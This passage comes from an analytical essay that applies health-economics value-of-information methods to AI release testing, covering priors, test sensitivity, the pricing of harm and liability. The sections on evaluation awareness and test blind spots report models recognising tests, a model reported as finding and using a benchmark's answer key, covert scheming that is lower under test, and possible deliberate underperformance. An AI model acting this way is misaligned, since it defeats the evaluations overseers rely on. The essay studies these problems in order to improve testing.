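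Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to lengthen the list. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat this regularly. Their precedent is the US terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta in a south-westerly wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour.

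Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked what the attack would cost them but not how likely it was, and for AI the probability may well be the harder part to estimate. A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the underwriters independent of the writers, and they argue that working through the details can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. They support the proposal with a mathematical model in which the process gives better estimates than relying only on past events, but the process has no track record for AI.

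A developer who tried all these sources would probably end up with several different priors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved problems in the field, including how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and other evidence into one risk model.

### Changing only the prior

The release example shows how much the choice of prior matters. Everything in this table except the prior is the same as before.

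| Probability of danger | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI, quick test | EVSI, thorough test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Standard | $30m | $7m | $19m |
| 3.2% | Either | $97m | $68m | $82m |
| 5% | Added | $95m | $61m | $78m |
| 10% | Added | $90m | $42m | $66m |
| 20% | Added | $80m | $4m | $42m |

Perfect information is worth most when the prior is 3.2%, where the two options are equally good. Its value falls by $30m for each percentage point below that, because the developer has less to avoid when danger is less likely, and by only $1m for each point above it. Above 3.2%, the quick test loses value faster than perfect information does, because it sometimes clears a dangerous model. The test is worth something only if the prior is between 0.7% and 21%.

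The survey figures do not belong in this table because they describe AI as a whole over several years, not a single release. If a developer used them anyway, the quick test would be worthless at both the tournaments' highest figure of 0.35% and the Delphi study's 21.5%, because the developer would keep standard safeguards even after a flag in the first case and add safeguards even after a clear result in the second.

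The prior can also change which models should get the thorough test. With a 5% prior, it was best to start with the quick test and run the thorough one on any model it flagged. With a 10% prior, a flagged model has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, and running the thorough test on it is worth $10m, less than the $14m the test costs with a one-week delay. The developer should instead run the thorough test on models that pass the quick one. If the tests' errors are independent, this plan has a net value of $53m, compared with $42m for the quick test alone.

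### Calculating with several priors

When the evidence does not single out one prior, Iskandar suggests keeping every prior compatible with the evidence. The analyst calculates the value of information under each and reports the lowest and highest results.

The chemotherapy model has 12 priors, one for each combination of three versions of the treatment's effect, two sources for the risk of hospital admission and two for the risk of dying there. Iskandar also allows any weighted mixture of them. Under the main prior, the treatment that reduces side effects is better than standard care by about £150 per patient, and the EVPI is £329. Across the whole set, the EVPI ranges from £84 to £514. The best treatment also changes, because the conservative version of the evidence favours standard care.

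The top of this range is well above £349, the highest EVPI under any of the 12 original priors. It comes from a mixture that gives 37% of the weight to a prior favouring the new treatment and 63% to one favouring standard care. Someone who takes both priors seriously is less sure which treatment is better, so information is worth more to her than to someone who accepts only one. The release example also has its highest EVPI between the extremes: $97m, compared with $30m at 1% and $90m at 10%. An analyst who checked only those two probabilities would miss it.

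Some conclusions hold under every prior in the set. Suppose a funder supports research only if the value of perfect information per patient meets a threshold. The funder would support the research under every prior if the threshold were £50, and under none if it were £800. At £250, the decision depends on the prior. An analyst who used only the main prior would report £329 and recommend the research, without revealing that other defensible priors lead to the opposite advice.

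The usual calculation gives values from £84 to £514 depending on the prior, but choosing an option when the priors disagree requires a decision rule. Under a worst-case rule, the decision-maker calculates each option's expected net benefit under the prior least favourable to that option, then chooses the option with the highest result. Information is then worth the amount by which it raises this worst-case expected net benefit, which is about £189 for perfect information in the chemotherapy model.

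The worst-case value can be higher than every value in the range, so readers can't assume the £189 is a cautious estimate from within it. Suppose one option gains £1 in one situation and loses £1 in another, a second option does the reverse, and nobody can rule out any probability for either situation. Under any single prior, perfect information is worth at most £1. Under the worst-case rule it is worth £2, because either option could lose £1, while perfect information guarantees a gain of £1.

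If every prior from 1% to 10% is defensible in the release example, the EVPI ranges from $30m to $97m and the EVSI of the quick test from $7m to $68m. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would act as if the probability of danger were 10%, the figure least favourable to standard safeguards. At that prior, the EVPI would be $90m and the EVSI of the quick test $42m.

### Can a range be too wide?

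A range of priors is enough to decide whether to run a test if the test's price falls outside the range of values those priors give it. With priors from 1% to 10%, the developer should run the quick test if it costs less than $7m and skip it if it costs more than $68m. If the test costs $4m, it is worth running at any prior between 0.9% and 20%, and a panel of experts could more easily agree that the probability is in that interval than agree on a single figure.

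People can disagree even more about the priors and still agree on which of two tests is better. The thorough test is better than the quick one at both catching dangerous models and clearing harmless ones, so before costs it is worth at least as much under every prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of sets of priors, more informative experiments are also more valuable under a worst-case rule. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different figures for annual damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, and the order may matter more to a decision-maker than the figures.

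The objection is that defensible priors for AI may span a much wider range than 1% to 10%. If they ran from 0.1% to 25%, the quick test would be worth anything from nothing to $68m. Almost any realistic price would fall inside that range, so whether the test was worth buying would still depend on which prior was chosen. Someone also has to decide which priors are defensible. A developer in a hurry could leave out those that favour testing, and a regulator could add an extreme one to make the case look uncertain. Iskandar accepts that the results are only as good as the set of priors. If an analyst can defend a weight for each prior, he recommends averaging them and doing the ordinary calculation.

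The objection is much stronger for expensive tests than for cheap ones. The quick test is worth its $4m at any prior from 1% to 10%. But paying another $14m to use the thorough test instead is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is at least 2.9%, and no available source is precise enough to show whether it is.

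## What does a test result reveal about real-world danger?

An EVSI calculation needs a sampling model as well as a prior. The sampling model gives the probability of each test result given the truth. In the release example, it consisted of the test's sensitivity and specificity, which were made up, like the 5% prior.

### Why a randomised trial is easier to model

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 patients to a new drug and another 200 to existing care, then count the deaths. If the true death rates are 10% with the drug and 15% with existing care, they should expect about 20 and 30 deaths, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible result. Because of randomisation, the groups differ only by treatment and chance, and the trial directly measures the outcome the health service wants to prevent. The analyst may have to allow for missing data or unusual patients,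 but most of the sampling model follows from the trial's design.

The last step is the same for an AI evaluation. If a model succeeds at 30% of a certain kind of task, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible score on 100 such tasks. But the developer wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and the test's design doesn't show what success rate a dangerous model would have. It might be 90%, 30%, or even 0% if the model hid its ability.

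Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list assumptions that must be true for a low score to be good evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of every important route to harm. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous ones. And the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. If any of these assumptions is false, a dangerous model can pass. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify them for misuse by people, whose methods evaluators can study. They are much more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, which might find routes that no human would consider. The EU criteria for a suitable evaluation, such as realism, address some of these weaknesses but do not supply the probabilities.

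### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Two studies of biology novices from February 2026 show how much the choice of task can matter. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

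The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cites. Novices had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and usually got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This ratio and the one in the computer study measure different things, but the top of this interval is no higher than the bottom of the computer study's range.

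A developer who took the computer results as a measure of laboratory ability would probably have raised a false alarm about these models. In other cases, an unrealistic test could miss a danger because the model can do harm in a way the test leaves out.

The laboratory trial also shows how to calculate sensitivity when a study measures nearly the right thing. A trial's sensitivity to an effect of a given size is its statistical power, the probability that it will detect that effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, their trial had only about 36% power if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and 73% if AI tripled them.

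Suppose the developer in the release example relied on this trial, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If "dangerous" means doubling the odds, a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 3.4%. That is still above the 3.2% threshold, so the trial is worth nothing. If "dangerous" means tripling the odds, the probability falls to 1.5% and the trial is worth about $50m. Nobody can do this calculation for a written test, because no known score corresponds to a given rise in laboratory success.

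### Getting the most out of a model

In the computer study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best from the models. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where participants had four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

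METR (2026) points out in an article on the trial that such a study measures the model's ability and the participants' skill together. Users may become more skilled, and other companies may take months to build tools that make the model more useful. A trial conducted at release could therefore underestimate the danger over the model's lifetime. Recruiting more people would not correct this. For example, if no novices in the trial upload images, a larger sample reveals no more than a smaller one about what happens when people do.

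Testers can compensate by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers retrain the model and use versions without safety training, and the laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers turned off. This approach is reasonable for misuse, where testers only need to do at least as well as attackers. For a model that might act on its own, testers would have to find the limit of its ability, and the model might underperform on purpose.

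### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts from both and asked 12 models which was which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

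This measures what models can do when asked, but they may also notice tests unprompted and without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. All six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also had some internal distinction between test prompts and real ones.

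Researchers agree less about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and that adding such reasoning reduced it. This is fairly strong evidence because the researchers changed the reasoning directly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

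A model that recognises a test can also look more capable than it is. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. When a model has reason to hide misbehaviour, tests are more likely to understate it. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

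Running a test more times cannot reveal such a gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. For example, one could refuse every harmful request in tests and none in real use, while the other refuses half in both settings. Averaged over an equal mix of the two settings, both models refuse 50% of requests, no matter how many requests evaluators make. Evaluators have to compare the two settings to tell the models apart, and an ordinary evaluation covers only one.

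### Questions that overlap

A test can also be less informative than its number of questions suggests. Suppose it has 400 questions in 40 groups of ten, and each group tests one skill. A model that has the skill will tend to get the whole group right, so the results within a group are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

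400 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 73

For a model that scores 60%, the error bar is then about 11 percentage points either way. An evaluator who treated all the questions as independent would calculate only 5. Writing more questions for the same 40 skills would help very little, because together they can never be equivalent to more than 80 independent questions. Testing new skills would help much more.

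Evaluators rarely know the correlation, but they can estimate the standard error directly by resampling whole groups of questions, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend for related tasks. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives a formula for converting a standard error into an effective sample size. If m is the estimated proportion and σ is its standard error,

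effective sample size = m(1 − m) / σ² − 1

A score of 60% with a standard error of 5.75 points is as precise as a score from about 72 independent questions. The analyst can then calculate the EVSI using 72 as the sample size.

Whole benchmarks can overlap in the same way. METR notes that scores appear to be highly correlated across domains, so a second benchmark may add much less information than the first.

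### From capability to harm

Both biology studies measured "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance due to AI access.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither an early trial with 15 teams nor a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts found significant uplift. Later trials found that Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied people's performance by 1.70 and Claude Opus 4 by 2.53. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials were one reason the company put Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. That decision was much like the one in the release example.

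Even these trials test much less than an attack would require. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, combine the steps and avoid the police.

Estimates of the remaining steps rest on judgement alone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, then estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The fivefold increase in laboratory success from 5% to 25% roughly doubled the estimated risk. One reason may be that human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using AI.

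These answers are the closest thing available to a function that turns a test result into harm, but they are weak evidence. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the true figure, and the median virologist expected 40%. People who misjudged the laboratory work by that much could easily misjudge the later steps too, and no trial will correct those errors. Their original risk estimates also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

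### How health economists value biased evidence

Health economists can allow for O'Hagan's "data gap" when they value a study. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the example of a model that predicts how many strokes a cut in traffic pollution would prevent. One input is the share of fine-particle pollution that comes from transport in one area, but the only estimate is an average for the whole region.

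The analysts treat the local share and the regional share as separate unknowns. The local share equals the regional share plus an unknown bias, added on a log-odds scale to keep the share between 0% and 100%. The bias is zero on average, and its spread is wider the less the analysts trust the regional figure.

They compared two levels of trust. In the first, they were 90% sure that the local share was no more than 20% larger than the regional one. In the second, they allowed it to be up to 50% larger. The greater possible bias made the number of strokes prevented more uncertain. Relative to that uncertainty, a study of the local area became more valuable and a study of the region less valuable. Even a very large regional study could not be worth more than the EVPPI for the regional share, because knowing that share exactly would still leave the bias unknown.

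An AI benchmark result is like the regional average, and what criminals could do with the model is like the local share. When evaluators have little reason to think the two are close, they should shift effort from enlarging the benchmark to running realistic studies.

Data from other areas can show how large the bias might be. When six other areas differed widely, learning the local share exactly would have cut the standard deviation of the number of strokes prevented from 669 to 244. When the six were similar, the standard deviation would have fallen only from 247 to 103, because the other areas already gave a good estimate of the local share. An analyst doing the same for AI would need both benchmark scores and human trials for several earlier models, and very few models have both.

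### A ceiling that more testing cannot raise

Now suppose that 20% of dangerous models would pass an evaluation however many items the developer ran, because they recognise the test or because it leaves out whatever makes them dangerous. With the release example's figures, even a test that never flags a harmless model is then worth at most

0.95 × $100m − 0.05 × 0.2 × $3,000m = $65m

The EVPI is $95m. The missing $30m is the expected harm from the dangerous models that pass, and no larger sample can recover it.

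The next table shows how quickly a test can reach this ceiling. It assumes that each of the other dangerous models gives a dangerous response to 5% of items, independently, and that harmless models never do. The developer adds safeguards after a single dangerous response.

| Items | EVSI if every dangerous model is detectable | EVSI if 20% are undetectable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $41m | $22m |
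| 50 | $83m | $56m |
| 100 | $94m | $64m |
| 1,000 | $95m | $65m |

Lengthening the test from 100 items to 1,000 adds less than $1m in either column. A different kind of test that caught half of the models this one cannot detect, without flagging any harmless ones, would add $15m.

The quick and thorough tests in the release example had sensitivities of 90% and 95%, assuming they could detect the danger at all. If both tests are unable to detect the danger in the same 20% of dangerous models, their actual sensitivities are 72% and 76%. The quick test is then worth $34m instead of $61m, and the thorough test $49.5m instead of $78m. The value of upgrading falls only from $17m to $15.5m, because missing those models reduces the value of both tests by almost the same amount.

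A shared blind spot reduces the value of the tests far more when the stakes are higher. With a loss of $30bn, requiring a model to pass both tests is worth about $61m if their errors are independent, but nothing if 20% of dangerous models can pass both. At that loss, even a test with no other flaws would be worthless if its blind spot covered more than about 6% of dangerous models.

### How testing can fall behind

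Blind spots can also appear because models improve faster than the tests do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a detection rate at each level. The evaluators' estimate of how dangerous a model is equals the highest level that any test detects. If a model has reached the top of the scale, the probability that the tests still fail to show that it has crossed a given danger threshold is

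e^(−A)

where A is the detection rate added up over every level from the threshold to the top.

Suppose the threshold is 5. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, A is 2.5 and the probability of missing the crossing is about 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, A falls to 0.9 and the probability rises to 41%. Quadrupling the rate up to level 6 would lower the probability to about 9%, despite the weak tests above that level. But when Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the range that the tests barely covered, the probability rose above 80%, even with the stronger tests at lower levels.

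In their model, tests never raise false alarms, so these probabilities fit easily into the release example. A test that misses 10% of dangerous models is worth $80m, and one that misses 40% is worth $35m. One that misses 80% is worth nothing, because the developer should add safeguards even if the model passes.

Bova and colleagues could not work out the detection rates of real evaluations from published results. Real tests raise false alarms, and their miss rates may change as AI models become more capable. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators would need separate experiments to calibrate each test. Their model can show what a given detection rate implies, but evaluators need to measure that rate first.

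### Which studies could measure sensitivity?

Such measurements could be valuable in themselves. Suppose a test with no false alarms misses either none or 80% of dangerous models, and the developer thinks the two are equally likely. On average it misses 40%, so it is worth $35m. A study that showed which rate was true would let the developer use the test if it misses none, when it is worth $95m, and ignore it if it misses 80%. The average of $95m and zero is $47.5m, which is $12.5m more than the test is worth without the study, so the study is worth $12.5m for this one release.

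One way to estimate a test's sensitivity is to try it on models already known to be dangerous, as doctors try a new diagnostic test on patients whose disease they have confirmed by other means. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. A developer could train a set of such models, mix them with harmless ones, and have evaluators test them all without knowing which is which. The share of the dangerous models that the evaluators flagged would be the estimate of sensitivity.

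The estimate of sensitivity would be rough unless the set of dangerous models was large. If the evaluators flagged 16 out of 20 dangerous models, the 95% interval for the sensitivity would run from 56% to 94%. A danger that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises during ordinary training.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving a model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. The difference in behaviour would show how much recognising a test distorts the results. The comparison does not work for tasks that exist only as tests, because they have no realistic version.

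Human trials could check whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model's help. METR proposes running them about twice a year and using the results to validate the quicker tests that developers run on each model. It acknowledges that this is suitable only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests fitting a regression to past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Developers could then save new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying.

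Vaccaro and colleagues also want each trial to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. In the release example, a percentage point of sensitivity is worth $1.5m and a point of specificity $0.95m, so the developer should accept a rise of up to 1.6 points in the false alarm rate for each point of power gained. With a lower prior or a smaller loss, false alarms would matter more, so a fixed 95% target will not suit every decision. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that the safe tasks used in place of dangerous ones should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This standard seems too low for a release decision, because it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

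Another problem with all the human trials is that they can measure sensitivity only if some of the models they study are dangerous. Trials of harmless models show how often a benchmark raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real danger. If developers are careful or lucky, there will be few dangerous models, and most of the evidence on sensitivity will have to come from planted dangers.

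## In what unit can harm be valued, and whose losses count?

In the release example, a dangerous model causes a loss of $3bn. A real developer could reach such a figure only by converting deaths, stolen data and damaged trust into dollars. NICE can make similar conversions for medicines because it measures health in QALYs, advises a service with one budget, and has an agreed exchange rate between QALYs and pounds. AI developers have no equivalent. Their products benefit customers and shareholders, the harm could fall on people in any country, and no single budget covers both.

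### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $14.2m to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2m for 2025. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1m, and prices and real incomes have risen since. The Environmental Protection Agency used about $11.7m until recently, according to Fortune (2026).

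At $14.2m per life, a loss of $3bn equals about 211 deaths. Suppose the developer expects a dangerous model to cause that many deaths and no other harm. If the developer values a life at $14.2m, it should add safeguards by default, and the quick test is worth $61m. If it values a life at $5m, the loss falls to about $1.1bn, standard safeguards become the default, and the test is worth $28m. The default changes at about $9m per life, which is almost exactly the department's figure for 2012.

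At NICE's rate of £35,000 per QALY, a death that loses forty years of full health is valued at £1.4m, so 211 deaths would be a loss of about £295m, or roughly $0.4bn. The quick test is worth nothing at that loss. NICE's rate differs so much from the American one partly because it reflects what a health service can afford, while the American rate reflects what people would pay to be safer. The American rate probably suits a release decision better, because the money for extra safeguards comes from the developer and its customers, not from a fixed health budget.

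The value of a statistical life is also a limited measure of harm. It comes from small risks to many people and leaves out injuries, theft and panic. Because it rises with income, using each country's own figure would give a death in a poor country less weight than a death in a rich one. A developer with users all over the world would have to choose between using national figures and using one figure for everybody.

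### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same idea to human extinction. At $10m per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. That is a large sum, but it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people could spread the payment over a decade or two. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

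How much to spend depends on whether the spending works. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend almost 1.8% of its income.

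Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. It assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
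| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5m instead of $10m | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5m to $15m, and the effectiveness of spending over almost its whole possible range. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. A government that spent 8% in those cases would waste the money, so research into whether safety spending works could be very valuable. Jones does not calculate that value, and he assumed the range for effectiveness rather than measuring it.

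Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main case, advanced AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner should develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can stop its development, this planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. Even a less risk-averse planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever to remove a 10% risk. That is far above Jones's 15.8%, but it is the most the planner would pay to eliminate a larger risk completely, while Jones calculates the best amount to spend on measures that only partly work.

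These estimates price the risk to a whole society, but a developer needs to know how much of that risk comes from one release. Suppose a dangerous model would add a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American. At $10m per life, avoiding that chance is worth $10 to each of 340 million people, or $3.4bn, which is close to the loss in the release example. But nobody can tell whether the right figure for a given model is one in a million or one in a billion.

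Extreme losses can make the calculation useless. If a dangerous model were certain to kill every American, the same arithmetic would give a loss of $3,400 trillion. The developer could then justify standard safeguards only if the probability of danger was below 1 in 34 million. No existing test could establish that, so every test would appear worthless. The multiplication is also doubtful, because a person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death cannot pay $10m to avoid certain death. Growiec and Prettner use a formula that allows for this, but the extinction risk it accepts depends heavily on how averse the planner is to risk. When their measure of risk aversion is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because the possible benefits are infinite. At 1 the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction, at 1.5 up to 0.28%, and at 2 up to about 0.001%. For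 losses this large, a maximum acceptable probability, debated and agreed in advance, is probably a better guide than an expected value.

### Should anyone put a price on these harms?

Some developers already weigh risks against benefits in their safety frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that cost-benefit analysis is "poorly suited" to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. The method works poorly for effects on public goods and for harms that nobody can quantify. Discrimination and human rights violations, for example, are hard to score even roughly. Some harms also build up over months of conversations, so a test of short exchanges would not show how large they become.

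Even if analysts could measure each harm, they might have no defensible way to add them up. A model could make cyberattacks cheaper, weaken trust in news and expose private data. A single total would hide the differences between these harms and could look more precise than the evidence supports.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. Their argument supports starting with added safeguards, but it doesn't specify how strong a clean test result must be before a developer removes them.

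Other industries use fixed limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they must still compare costs and benefits.

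A fixed limit on risk also implies a dollar value for the harm. Suppose a regulator allows standard safeguards only if the chance that a model is dangerous is below 1%. If standard safeguards would gain $100m, that limit is right only if the harm is valued at $9.9bn. If they would gain $1bn, the harm must be valued at $99bn. The same limit therefore values the same harm ten times as highly when the product is ten times as profitable. Supporters might call this an advantage, since the people at risk often receive none of the profit.

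Refusing to put a price on harm does not avoid the problem either. In January 2026, for example, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency's stated reason, that its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the EPA will keep estimating emission reductions while it considers other ways to value them.

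But the first rule under the new policy still gave the costs to industry a dollar value. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* quotes the law professor Richard Revesz as saying that benefits without a similar figure are easier to ignore. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Planet Detroit that using a value of zero for lives saved was "unprecedented". The EPA replied that it still considers health. It has also long made some rules on hazardous pollutants without pricing the benefits. But uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to give a range, and outsiders can still produce estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated about $780bn in harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of vehicle and power plant standards.

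An AI developer that declines to price harm still has to choose safeguards. In the release example, a developer that expects a dangerous model to cause 211 deaths but uses standard safeguards without a test is acting as if a life were worth less than about $9m. The developer may have had other reasons, such as a legal duty, but outsiders can still ask whether it would defend that upper limit in public and whether its other decisions are consistent with it.

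The developer may not need an exact price for harm to decide whether to buy a test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions robust decision making, which compares options across many possible futures instead of relying on one best estimate. If the quick test costs $4m, it is worth buying if the loss would be between about $0.5bn and $14.4bn. At $14.2m per life, that range is equivalent to 36 to about 1,000 deaths. People who cannot agree on a price for lost privacy might still agree that the total harm falls in that range.

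However, leaving out the unpriced harms can make a test look more valuable than it is, and an analyst might then remove safeguards too readily. If including those harms would raise the loss from $3bn to $10bn, for example, the quick test is worth $26m rather than $61m.

### When the developer bears only part of the loss

Suppose the developer itself would bear only $150m of the $3bn loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and the rest would fall on other people. It should then add safeguards only if the chance of danger is above

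$100m / ($100m + $150m) = 40%

A flag from the quick test raises the probability to 19%, and a flag from the thorough test raises it to 33%. The developer would use standard safeguards whatever the result of either test alone, so neither test alone is worth anything to it. To society, the quick test is worth $61m and the thorough one $78m. Both tests together would be worth only $4.5m to the developer before costs, even if their errors were independent.

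| Share of the $3bn that the developer bears | Its choice without a test | Value of the quick test to it | Value of the thorough test to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% ($150m) | Standard | $0 | $0 |
| 10% ($300m) | Standard | $0 | $4.75m |
| 50% ($1.5bn) | Standard | $48.5m | $62m |
| 100% ($3bn) | Added | $61m | $78m |

The developer would make the choices society wants once it bears about 17% of the loss, or $511m. It would then pay $4m for the quick test, add safeguards if the test raises a flag, and keep the standard ones if the result is clear.

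The developer's gain may also differ from society's. It may be smaller, because customers keep part of the benefit of a more useful model. If the developer would receive only $20m of the $100m gain, then even if it bore only $150m of the loss, it should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 12%, and the quick test would be worth about $3m to it. However, sales that a developer wins from its rivals are a gain to the developer but may be no gain to society.

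Attitudes to risk can also differ. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Such a person might risk everyone's safety even if the company had to pay for all the harm.

### Liability, regulation and public money

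Jones notes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no say in them. Legal liability would make the companies pay for these effects, but only if victims can prove what caused the harm, and records of attacks often do not show what AI contributed. If victims could prove the model's role in one case out of ten, a developer liable for the full $3bn would expect to pay only $300m and would have no use for the quick test.

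Bankruptcy also limits liability. A company with $1bn of assets cannot pay for a $3bn loss, but in this example it would still run the quick test and act on the result. If the loss were $30bn, it would still act as if it could lose only $1bn, and would use standard safeguards after a clear result. Society would then be $74m worse off on average than if the company had always added safeguards. Liability is therefore least reliable for the largest losses, unless the law also requires enough insurance to cover them.

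A regulator can require the test directly, but this achieves nothing if the developer may ignore the result. Also requiring the developer to add safeguards after a flag would make society $116m better off on average. Of this, $55m comes from ending the practice of always using standard safeguards and $61m from the information in the test. To write such a rule well, the regulator needs its own estimates of the probability and the loss.

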